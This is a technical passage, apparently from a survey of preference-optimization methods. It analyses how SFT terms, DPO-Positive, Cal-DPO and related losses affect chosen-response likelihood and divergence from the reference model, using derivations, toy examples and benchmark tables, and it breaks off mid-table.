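The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected probabilities, so no value of $\beta$ determines how large the two probabilities are. The most common repair adds a loss on the chosen probability alone. Developers already have such a loss from the previous stage of training, the SFT loss, and adding it with a weight $\lambda$ gives

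$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The SFT term costs almost nothing to compute, because DPO needs $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ anyway.

### How the two gradients combine

Let $s = \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is again the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A gradient step on one pair now moves the parameters along

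$$(\beta s + \lambda)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \beta s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

As the margin widens, $s$ shrinks towards zero and so do both DPO contributions, while the SFT contribution keeps its weight $\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, DPO's weight on the chosen response is ten times the SFT term's at the first step. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 29 nats, and beyond that the SFT term's is larger.

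Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, derive the same effect in terms of probabilities. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ for the reference's ratio of the two, raised to the power $\beta$. The DPO loss on the pair is $\log(1 + \alpha(\pi^-/\pi^+)^\beta)$. As the rejected probability approaches zero,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} \approx -\,\alpha\beta\,\frac{(\pi^-)^{\beta}}{(\pi^+)^{\beta+1}} \to 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} \to -\frac{\lambda}{\pi^+}.$$

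The combined loss therefore still rewards a higher chosen probability after DPO has stopped doing so. (The paper prints the SFT term with the wrong sign in the loss, but its gradient is correct.)

Yan and colleagues also find that the derivative with respect to $\pi^-$ goes to infinity, and they conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses is partly an artifact of differentiating with respect to probabilities. A change in the parameters alters a probability in proportion to its current size, and this factor of $\pi^-$ cancels the divergence. In terms of log-probabilities, DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses the same weight, $\beta s$, which shrinks for both together.

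Their toy experiment does show the pattern that the SFT term should prevent. A small network assigned probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts, and only eight of the responses appeared in the preference data. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two absent responses gained. The set-up exaggerates the effect, as the paper acknowledges, because it repeats the same few pairs far more often than language-model training would.

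The SFT term does not guarantee that the chosen likelihood rises at every step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, a small step on the pair lowers the chosen log-probability whenever

$$g_w \cdot g_l > \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta s}\right)\|g_w\|^2.$$

This can happen when the two responses share many tokens, so that lowering the likelihood of one also lowers the likelihood of the other. At the first step, with the same $\beta$ and $\lambda$ as above, the SFT term raises the threshold by only 10%, but the threshold grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. A small SFT weight may therefore allow the chosen likelihood to fall early in training and reverse the fall later.

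### Where the target responses come from

Whether the SFT term acts as a penalty on divergence depends on the source of its target responses. Suppose a developer samples them from the reference model instead of taking the chosen responses from the dataset. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

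The entropy $H$ of the reference does not depend on $\theta$, so minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL. The loss is lowest when the policy equals the reference, and its expected gradient there is zero. On average, it therefore has no effect at the start of training and pushes the policy back toward the reference only after the policy has moved.

When its targets come from the reference, the SFT term also distinguishes the two policies in Song and colleagues' counterexample. The bad policy there has the same DPO loss as the ideal policy $\pi^*$, but it lowers the log-probability of every response in the reference's support by 0.1 nats. With the SFT term added, the total loss is $0.1\lambda$ lower for $\pi^*$ than for the bad policy.

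The supervised loss is usually computed on the chosen responses. If these follow a distribution $D$, the expected loss is $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of $D$, so it is lowest when $\pi_\theta = D$. Unless $D$ equals the reference, the loss pulls the policy away from the reference from the first step.

How far away depends on how the pairs were made. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference, then

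$$D(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(y \text{ beats another sample}) \le 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

No response is more than twice as likely under $D$ as under the reference, so a policy that copied $D$ exactly would have a reverse KL of at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. There is no such limit when the chosen responses come from people or other language models, because those responses may include text that the reference would almost never generate.

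When the dataset has one chosen response per prompt, the SFT loss can pull the policy far from the reference even if the target distribution is close to it. A policy flexible enough to memorize that response can lower the SFT loss to zero by always producing it. Its reverse KL is then $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, which is 300 nats for a 300-token response that the reference predicts at an average of one nat per token. Developers do not normally get close to this extreme because they train for only one or a few epochs, but the SFT loss still pushes the policy toward it, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens that push.

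Forward KL does not limit reverse KL either. A policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes one string with reference probability $e^{-1000}$ has a forward KL of 0.01 nats but a reverse KL of about 10 nats. A small forward KL limits how often the policy can write text that the reference would almost never write, but not how improbable that text is under the reference.

### The same loss in two small examples

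The three-response example, in which the only preference in the data is for a over b, shows the effect of the choice of targets. Adding $-\lambda \log \pi(a)$ to the DPO loss leaves only one minimizer, the policy that always answers a. This policy minimizes both terms, so the result holds for every positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Liu and colleagues use it to show how the SFT term keeps probability away from c, the worst response.

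If the targets are sampled from the reference instead, the loss holds c at exactly 0.10, its reference probability, and $\lambda$ determines how much of the remaining 0.90 stays with b. The last three rows of the table show values calculated directly at $\beta = 1$.

| Loss | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, nearest solution | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
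| DPO, farthest limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| DPO + SFT on chosen, any $\lambda > 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| DPO + SFT on reference samples, $\lambda \to 0$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| DPO + SFT on reference samples, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| DPO + SFT on reference samples, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Adding an SFT term on chosen responses rules out the DPO solutions that diverge most from the reference, by up to 2.30 nats, but it doesn't lead to the closest solution. Training ends at 0.80 nats, compared with 0.60 for the closest solution, because the SFT term also removes the probability that the reference gave to c. If the term instead uses samples from the reference as targets, changing its weight does control the divergence.

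The result at 0.80 nats is this close to the reference only because the reference already gave response *a* 45% of the time. In Asadi and colleagues' example, the reference probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are 0.02 and 0.01, and the DPO loss fixes only their ratio, at 20 to 1. Among the solutions with that ratio, a very small SFT weight selects the one with the highest chosen probability, where the two probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. That policy is 3.75 nats from the reference. The nearest solution has probabilities of about 0.022 and 0.001, keeps all other responses in their original proportions, and is less than 0.01 nats away. The SFT term prevents probability from leaking to unknown responses by moving nearly all of it onto one known response, which takes the policy far from its reference.

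### The theory behind RPO

Liu and colleagues give the most developed argument for the SFT term. They call DPO with this term Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and derive it by treating rewards cautiously where the data leave them uncertain.

Their starting point is a contest between a policy and a reward model. For each policy $\pi$, an adversary picks the reward model $r$ that minimizes

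$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r),$$

and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest resulting value. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward model on the preference data, and $\eta$ sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's reward compared with fitting the data. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

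The adversary increases $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ if it lowers rewards that the data determine, but it can freely lower the others. In the three-response example, it can give c a very low reward without increasing $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$, so a policy gains nothing by moving towards c. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this principle pessimism.

The guarantee concerns the true expected reward $J$. For any comparison policy $\pi$, define the error of a reward model on a pair of responses as

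$$\delta_r(x,y,y') = \big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest possible ratio, over all reward models in the class, of the mean error under $\pi$ and the baseline to the root-mean-square error on the data. (It is zero if no such ratio is positive.) It is small when any reward model that fits the data also predicts the reward of $\pi$ well. With $N$ comparisons, rewards between 0 and $R$, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability

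$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class. The data only have to cover the policy $\pi$ that the learned policy is compared against. This condition, called partial coverage, is far weaker than the global coverage that DPO needs.

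The theorem limits lost reward but does little to limit divergence. The KL on the right-hand side is the comparison policy's, not the learned policy's. The learned policy's log-ratios are still capped at the usual $R/\beta$, but with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$ that cap is $R\sqrt{N}$, which grows with the number of comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons and $R = 4.6$, the cap is about 1,100 nats.

The constants are also large. At $R = 4.6$, the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 10,000, and with 60,000 comparisons the bound exceeds 25 even if $C(\pi)$ is zero and $\iota$ is 1. No policy can fall short by more than 4.6, so the bound is uninformative here. It becomes useful with a smaller reward range or much more data.

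Nobody could run this contest directly on a language model, because it requires a new worst-case reward model for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues turn it into a simple loss in three steps:

1. Exchange the order of the two optimizations, so that the reward model comes first and the policy then responds to it.
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed reward model, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the policy's part of the objective is worth $\eta\beta \log Z_r(x)$.
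3. Rewrite the reward in terms of that policy, as in DPO.

The second step leaves $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[-r(x,y') + \beta\log Z_r(x)]$ beside the preference loss. Since $r(x,y') - \beta \log Z_r(x)$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $y'$ under $\pi_r$, this expression becomes

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_r(y' \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

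This is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses with weight $\lambda = \eta\beta$, and the preference loss becomes the DPO loss. The theory allows any baseline that the data cover. Using the reference as the baseline gives the forward KL, while using the distribution of chosen responses gives the usual SFT term. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in their experiments, so their derivation does not show that the term they tested penalizes moving away from the reference.

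### Why the guarantee needs convexity

The exchange in the first step is valid only under certain conditions on the class of reward models. The main condition holds if the class is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Linear reward models form a convex class, but the rewards that a neural network can express generally do not, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of the same size.

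Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the practical loss can fail without this condition, even in a case where the original contest succeeds. They take the targets from the reference, so the failure also affects the forward-KL version of the term.

Their construction has two prompts, four responses and only two candidate reward models. On the important prompt, the rewards are:

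| Response | Reference probability | First reward model (true) | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

The dataset has $n$ comparisons between samples from the reference. For large $n$, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in it. When this happens, the data fit both reward models equally well. The SFT term is also the same for the two corresponding policies, because they are mirror images and the reference gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same probability. The combined loss is therefore equal for both policies at any SFT weight, and minimizing it may return the policy for the wrong reward model.

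With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that policy answers $a_2$, which earns no reward, about 96% of the time. Its average reward on this prompt is 0.02, and it is 7.1 nats from the reference. A policy that always answers $a_0$ would earn 0.5 and be 0.69 nats from the reference, and the data cover $a_0$ well.

The original contest would favor $a_0$, whose reward is the same under both models. A convex class would also solve the problem, because it would contain the average of the two reward models, which gives $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ a reward of 1/2 each. The combined loss is lower for that average than for either model, and the corresponding policy mostly answers $a_0$ because the reference rarely produces $a_1$ or $a_2$.

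Raising $\beta$ stops the policy from favoring the risky response $a_2$. On the second prompt, however, $a_0$ is best under both reward models, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference to take full advantage of it. Huang and colleagues prove that once $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, the shortfall in reward is still at least of order $1/\log n$, whereas the guarantee for RPO bounds it by order $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 60,000 comparisons, $\log n$ is about 11 and $\sqrt{N}$ is about 245.

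The counterexample uses an extreme policy class with only two policies, neither of which is the sensible one that always answers $a_0$. A language model could represent that policy. The result therefore refutes a general guarantee for DPO with an SFT term, but it gives no estimate of how often such failures occur in practice. Huang and colleagues describe the convexity condition as unrealistic for language models, so the guarantee that depends on it does not carry over to them.

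Two other groups proposed closely related losses in the same year. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds the value of the best policy to the objective for fitting the reward model. Its guarantee covers linear models, which provide the missing convexity. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to reproduce the reward gaps of explicit reward models and uses a set of such models to be cautious. Huang and colleagues apply their criticism to all three approaches. They also note that when a model collects new comparisons during training, subtracting the SFT term encourages exploration and, unlike the version that adds it, has guarantees without convexity.

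### What the experiments measured

The main experiments on the SFT term report chosen likelihoods, win rates or accuracy, but none reports the reverse KL to the starting model. Huang and colleagues do measure KL, but they compare plain DPO with their own method, which uses a chi-squared penalty.

Liu and colleagues followed the training recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The first recipe starts from a Mistral model fine-tuned on dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and trains on UltraFeedback. The second starts from a Gemma model and trains on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005 after comparing results on held-out prompts, and kept $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size the same for DPO and RPO. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2 reports win rates as percentages.

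| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before preference training | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Mistral, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma, before preference training | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO scored higher everywhere, though the difference for Gemma on AlpacaEval was negligible. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. The standard error at that sample size is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. The official Zephyr-7b-beta, also trained with DPO, scored 13.20 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while the paper's own DPO run scored 21.15. That gap is larger than the gain from adding the SFT term.

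The chosen responses had a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of less overoptimization. But the SFT term directly rewards a higher log-probability on these responses, so a rise shows a better fit to them rather than a smaller divergence from the reference. For the Mistral model, the raw win rate also improved more than the length-controlled one. This suggests that its answers got longer, and longer answers tend to increase the reverse KL per response.

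Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback from a single SFT checkpoint, with the weight $\lambda$ of the SFT term set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The AlpacaEval score was highest at 0.03, and they compared that setting with plain DPO and their own method, Hybrid-DPO. The agreement rate is the share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

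| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Agreement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO + SFT, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The SFT term raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points but did not change the raw win rate. With 805 questions, sampling error alone is around 1.5 points for each model, and the setting was the best of five tried on the same benchmark.

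The weight of 0.03 is effectively much smaller because the SFT loss appears to be averaged over tokens. Yuan and colleagues stopped at a weight of 0.5 because it made the SFT and DPO terms about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the SFT loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible per token but far too low for a whole response, which implies that they averaged over tokens. For a response of 300 tokens, a weight of 0.03 on the average corresponds to 0.0001 on the full log-probability. DPO's weight at the first step is $\beta/2$, or 0.005 at $\beta = 0.01$, which is 50 times larger. Published coefficients are comparable only when the papers normalize by length in the same way.

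Hybrid-DPO improves results by constraining the policy less closely to the reference. It differs from DPO only on pairs where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, and it treats the reference as neutral on those pairs. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference favors the rejected response by 3 nats. DPO's gradient weight falls to 0.12 while the policy still favors the rejected response by 1 nat. Under Hybrid-DPO, the weight reaches 0.12 only when the policy favors the chosen response by 2 nats. The log-ratios of the two responses then differ by 5 nats instead of 2. Hybrid-DPO therefore pushes the policy further from the reference on these pairs, yet it beat the SFT term on all three measures, so benchmark gains in this comparison are not evidence of smaller divergence.

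The largest reported gain from the SFT term is in mathematical reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled many solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70b-chat and paired those that reached the correct answer with those that did not. They then trained the model with DPO plus an SFT term on the correct solutions, with the term divided by length and given a weight of 1. One round of training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 55.6% to 73.1% with the SFT term and to 61.8% without it. The likelihood of the correct solutions rose with the term but fell under plain DPO.

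Two features of this experiment may explain why the term helped more than it did on chat data. First, the SFT term had a larger weight. For a solution of 100 tokens, a weight of 1 on the per-token average log-probability corresponds to 0.01 on the full log-probability, about a hundred times the best setting in the Llama-3-8B sweep. Second, the targets came from the model itself. Sampling from the reference and keeping only correct solutions gives a distribution whose reverse KL from the reference is exactly $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. This is 0.69 nats for a problem the model solves half the time and 3.4 nats for one it solves once in 30 attempts. An SFT term with these targets therefore pulls the policy towards a distribution fairly close to the reference, at least when there are enough different correct solutions to prevent memorization. The paper measured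 accuracy and likelihood but not KL, so it is unknown how close the trained policy came to that distribution.

Meta used the same term for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT loss on the chosen responses with a coefficient of 0.2. Meta says it added the term to stabilize training by preserving the desired format of the answers and to stop the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. The term can do both without keeping the model close to its starting point, and the report gives no KL measurement of its effect.

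## Penalizing a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses

An SFT term raises the likelihood of chosen responses throughout training, whether or not DPO has lowered it. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

### How DPO-Positive works

Let $\Delta$ again be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the form that *Rethinking DPO* gives, the loss on a pair is

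$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - \lambda d)\big), \qquad d = \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of nats by which the chosen response has fallen below its reference log-probability. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 5 and 500. (The abbreviation DPOP usually means this method, but Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses it for a different one, which lowers the likelihood of the reference model's own greedy response.)

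Suppose the chosen response falls from a log-probability of −50 to −60 during training, and the rejected one from −52 to −90. The log-ratios are −10 and −38, so $\Delta = 28$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss is 0.06, so this pair has little further effect on training, even though the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. With $\lambda = 5$ the penalty subtracts 50 from the margin of 28, and the loss rises to 2.3.

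The penalty restores the gradient as well as the loss. At this point, DPO's weight on the chosen response is 0.006, while DPO-Positive's is 0.54. DPO-Positive also raises the weight on the rejected response, from 0.006 to 0.09, because the penalty is inside the sigmoid and the whole pair counts as badly ranked again.

A policy can therefore offset the penalty without restoring the chosen response. If the rejected response falls to 88 nats below its reference log-probability, the loss returns to 0.06 even though the chosen response is still 10 nats below its own. At $\lambda = 500$, the rejected response would have to fall by more than 5,000 nats, which is unlikely in practice.

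While the penalty is active, a small gradient step on one pair can lower the chosen log-probability only if

$$g_w \cdot g_l > (1 + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. At $\lambda = 5$ this requires the rejected gradient to be more than six times as long as the chosen one. But the penalty starts at zero, so the first steps are plain DPO steps. It also switches off as soon as the chosen response is back at its reference probability, so DPO-Positive gives the chosen response no more push above that point than DPO does.

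### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites several groups, including Pal and colleagues, who connect falling likelihood with pairs whose two responses are very similar. Such pairs are common. In one UltraFeedback example from the paper, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

Similar pairs cause trouble because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If both responses begin with the same words, the probability of those words appears in both log-ratios and cancels. A worked solution that ends in 12 and a copy that ends in 13 therefore give DPO a signal about the final number but none about the reasoning before it. If updates from other pairs lower the probability of that reasoning, the loss does not counteract the fall. DPO-Positive penalizes it because $d$ depends on the log-probability of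 the whole chosen response, although an equal gain on the final number can still offset a loss on the shared words.

If two responses differ early and then continue with the same words, lowering the probability of those words in the rejected response can also lower it in the chosen one. Yang and colleagues found that, in Llama-3-8B after SFT, the gradients for the two responses pointed in broadly the same direction (their inner product was positive) for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs.

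### What the penalty bounds

Large positive log-ratios drive up the reverse KL, but DPO-Positive discourages large negative ones, and only on the chosen responses in the dataset.

In the three-response example, DPO-Positive does not remove DPO's worst solutions. The penalty is finite for any positive probability of a, while the margin grows without limit as the probability of b goes to zero. The loss can therefore approach zero however much probability goes to c, and the reverse KL of these solutions still ranges from 0.60 to 2.30 nats. *Rethinking DPO* notes more generally that the loss is at its minimum whenever the rejected probability is zero and the chosen probability is not.

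Adding $\lambda d$ to the DPO loss as a separate term, outside the sigmoid, would work better here. It leaves only the solutions in which $a$ has a probability of at least 0.45. Of these, the one farthest from the reference gives $a$ a probability of 0.45 and $c$ a probability of 0.55, at a reverse KL of 0.94 nats.

That cap depends on c having a reference probability of 0.10. If the reference gave c one chance in a million and split the rest evenly between a and b, the farthest remaining solution would be 6.6 nats from the reference. With one chance in a trillion, it would be 13.5 nats away. Real chosen responses are also far less probable than a. Keeping a 300-token response at its reference probability of $e^{-300}$ leaves practically all of the policy's probability free to move to other responses.

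If the data covered every possible response, this requirement would force the policy to equal the reference. No response could fall below its reference probability, and because both distributions sum to one, none could rise above it either. With partial coverage, the penalty protects only the stored responses and any other text the network happens to treat the same way.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker RLHF objective, in which the KL sum includes only the responses in the dataset.

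The weaker objective even rewards a fall in likelihood. Each response adds $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the KL, which is negative when $\pi$ is below $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and lowest at $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/e$. In the full KL, positive terms from other responses offset the negative ones. When the sum omits those positive terms, the best policy cuts every stored response to at most 37% of its reference probability, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. Pipano and colleagues call this condition mild because a dataset usually contains only two responses per prompt.

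### Losses that set a target

Several later methods try to fix where the two log-ratios end up, instead of adding a penalty for one kind of fall. Yang and colleagues make the smallest change. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below one, so that the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

$$\beta\left(f\,\Delta + (1-f)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right).$$

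Written this way, DPO-Shift is DPO with a small reward for raising the chosen likelihood, with no target value or upper limit. Yang and colleagues prove that the change in the chosen log-likelihood after one DPO-Shift step differs from the change after one DPO step by an amount proportional to $1-f$, and that this difference is positive when the two gradients agree on average. The preference margin usually shrinks in exchange.

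With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B scored 6.74 at $f = 0.9$, 6.51 with DPO and 6.12 at $f = 0.5$. At $f = 1.05$, where the rejected response counts slightly more than the chosen one, the model soon produced unreadable text. These results suggest that small changes in the balance between the two responses have large effects, but they don't measure how far either model moved from its reference.

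Asadi and colleagues' method, C-3DPO, adds an equality constraint that they found missing from DPO. It penalizes the model when the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses, or the sum of their log-probabilities, differs from the value under the reference. If the constraint holds exactly and the labels are softened, the chosen response must end above its reference probability and the rejected one below.

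In their example, with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and a target ratio of 20 to 1, keeping the combined probability fixed gives about 0.029 and 0.0014. Keeping the sum of the log-probabilities fixed gives 0.063 and 0.0032. If all other responses keep their proportions, the two policies are 0.007 and 0.03 nats from the reference, compared with 3.75 nats for the policy trained with a very small SFT term. But C-3DPO does not require the other responses to keep their proportions. With the pair's combined probability fixed, the remaining 97% of the probability could all move to a response with a reference probability of one in a million, putting the policy 13.4 nats from the reference.

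Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set an explicit target for each response. Writing $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two log-ratios, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \left(\rho_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\rho_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5 nats. The squared terms penalize overshooting a target as well as falling short, so widening the margin eventually increases the loss, and $\beta$ again determines where training should end. In the three-response example, the loss has a single minimizer. At $\beta = 1$ it is roughly (0.77, 0.23, 0), which is 0.25 nats from the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy almost always answers a and is 0.78 nats from the reference. Both policies are close to the reference because a and b make up 90% of its probability. With two long responses among a practically endless number,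 meeting both targets would barely constrain the probabilities of the rest.

Xiao and colleagues state a theorem that the reverse KL from the policy to the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is at most the Cal-DPO loss, in an idealized version that uses the true rewards and averages over samples from the reference. As stated, the bound fails without a coverage condition. For example, if every response has a reward of zero, $\pi^*$ is the reference. If one response has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, a policy that raises its probability to 10% and scales all other probabilities by 0.9 has a loss of about 0.12, but its reverse KL is 2.4 nats. The average over reference samples gives almost no weight to the large error on the rare response, as in Song and colleagues' second counterexample to DPO.

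Cal-DPO had higher win rates than DPO-Positive and DPO on both summarization and dialogue. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 59.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% for DPO-Positive and 57.6% for DPO. On a dialogue dataset, Cal-DPO's win rate was 64.6%, while DPO-Positive's was 57.9%, slightly below DPO's 59.4%. Xiao and colleagues compare the methods on win rates, rewards and perplexity, none of which measures distance from the reference.

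Pipano and colleagues instead derive the loss from a different divergence. Their method, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. This function is lowest at $t = 1$, so it does not reward a fall. The resulting loss divides each log-ratio by $t$, so small declines have a large effect. If the chosen response's probability is unchanged, a rejected response with a log-probability only 2.4 nats below its reference value gives the same loss as a 28-nat margin under DPO. Training may therefore stop after the policy has moved much less, as it does with a larger $\beta$. Pipano and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by tracking chosen log-ratios, win rates and benchmark scores.

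*Rethinking DPO* proposes BDPO, which limits how much a policy can reduce its loss by suppressing the rejected response. BDPO replaces the policy's probability of that response in the DPO loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, lowering the policy's probability of the rejected response to zero adds only 0.69 nats to the margin, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. For a single pair, the only policy that minimizes the loss always produces the chosen response, as with an SFT term on chosen responses.

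These losses differ clearly in the earlier numerical case, where the log-ratios are −10 and −38. The last two columns show how strongly a gradient step raises (+) or lowers (−) each log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$. Cal-DPO has a different scale, so the sizes of its values can't be compared with those of the other losses.

| Loss | Value | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.06 | +0.006 | −0.006 |
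| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.07 | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| SquaredPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BDPO, equal mixture | 1.26 | +0.07 | 0 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 2.3 | +0.54 | −0.09 |
| Cal-DPO | 1,314 | +30 | +66 |

DPO-Shift and SquaredPO may make training less likely to reach this state, but they would do little to reverse it. Only Cal-DPO raises the likelihood of the rejected response as well. DPO-Positive lowers that likelihood further, which leaves more probability for other text.

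### Measured divergence

*Rethinking DPO* reports the mean KL after training for four of these losses. Each run trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback (about 640 pairs), with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO-Positive used $\lambda = 5$, and the SFT term had a weight of 1. The table also gives scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. These scores come from separate, more ordinary training runs.

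| Method | Mean KL | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
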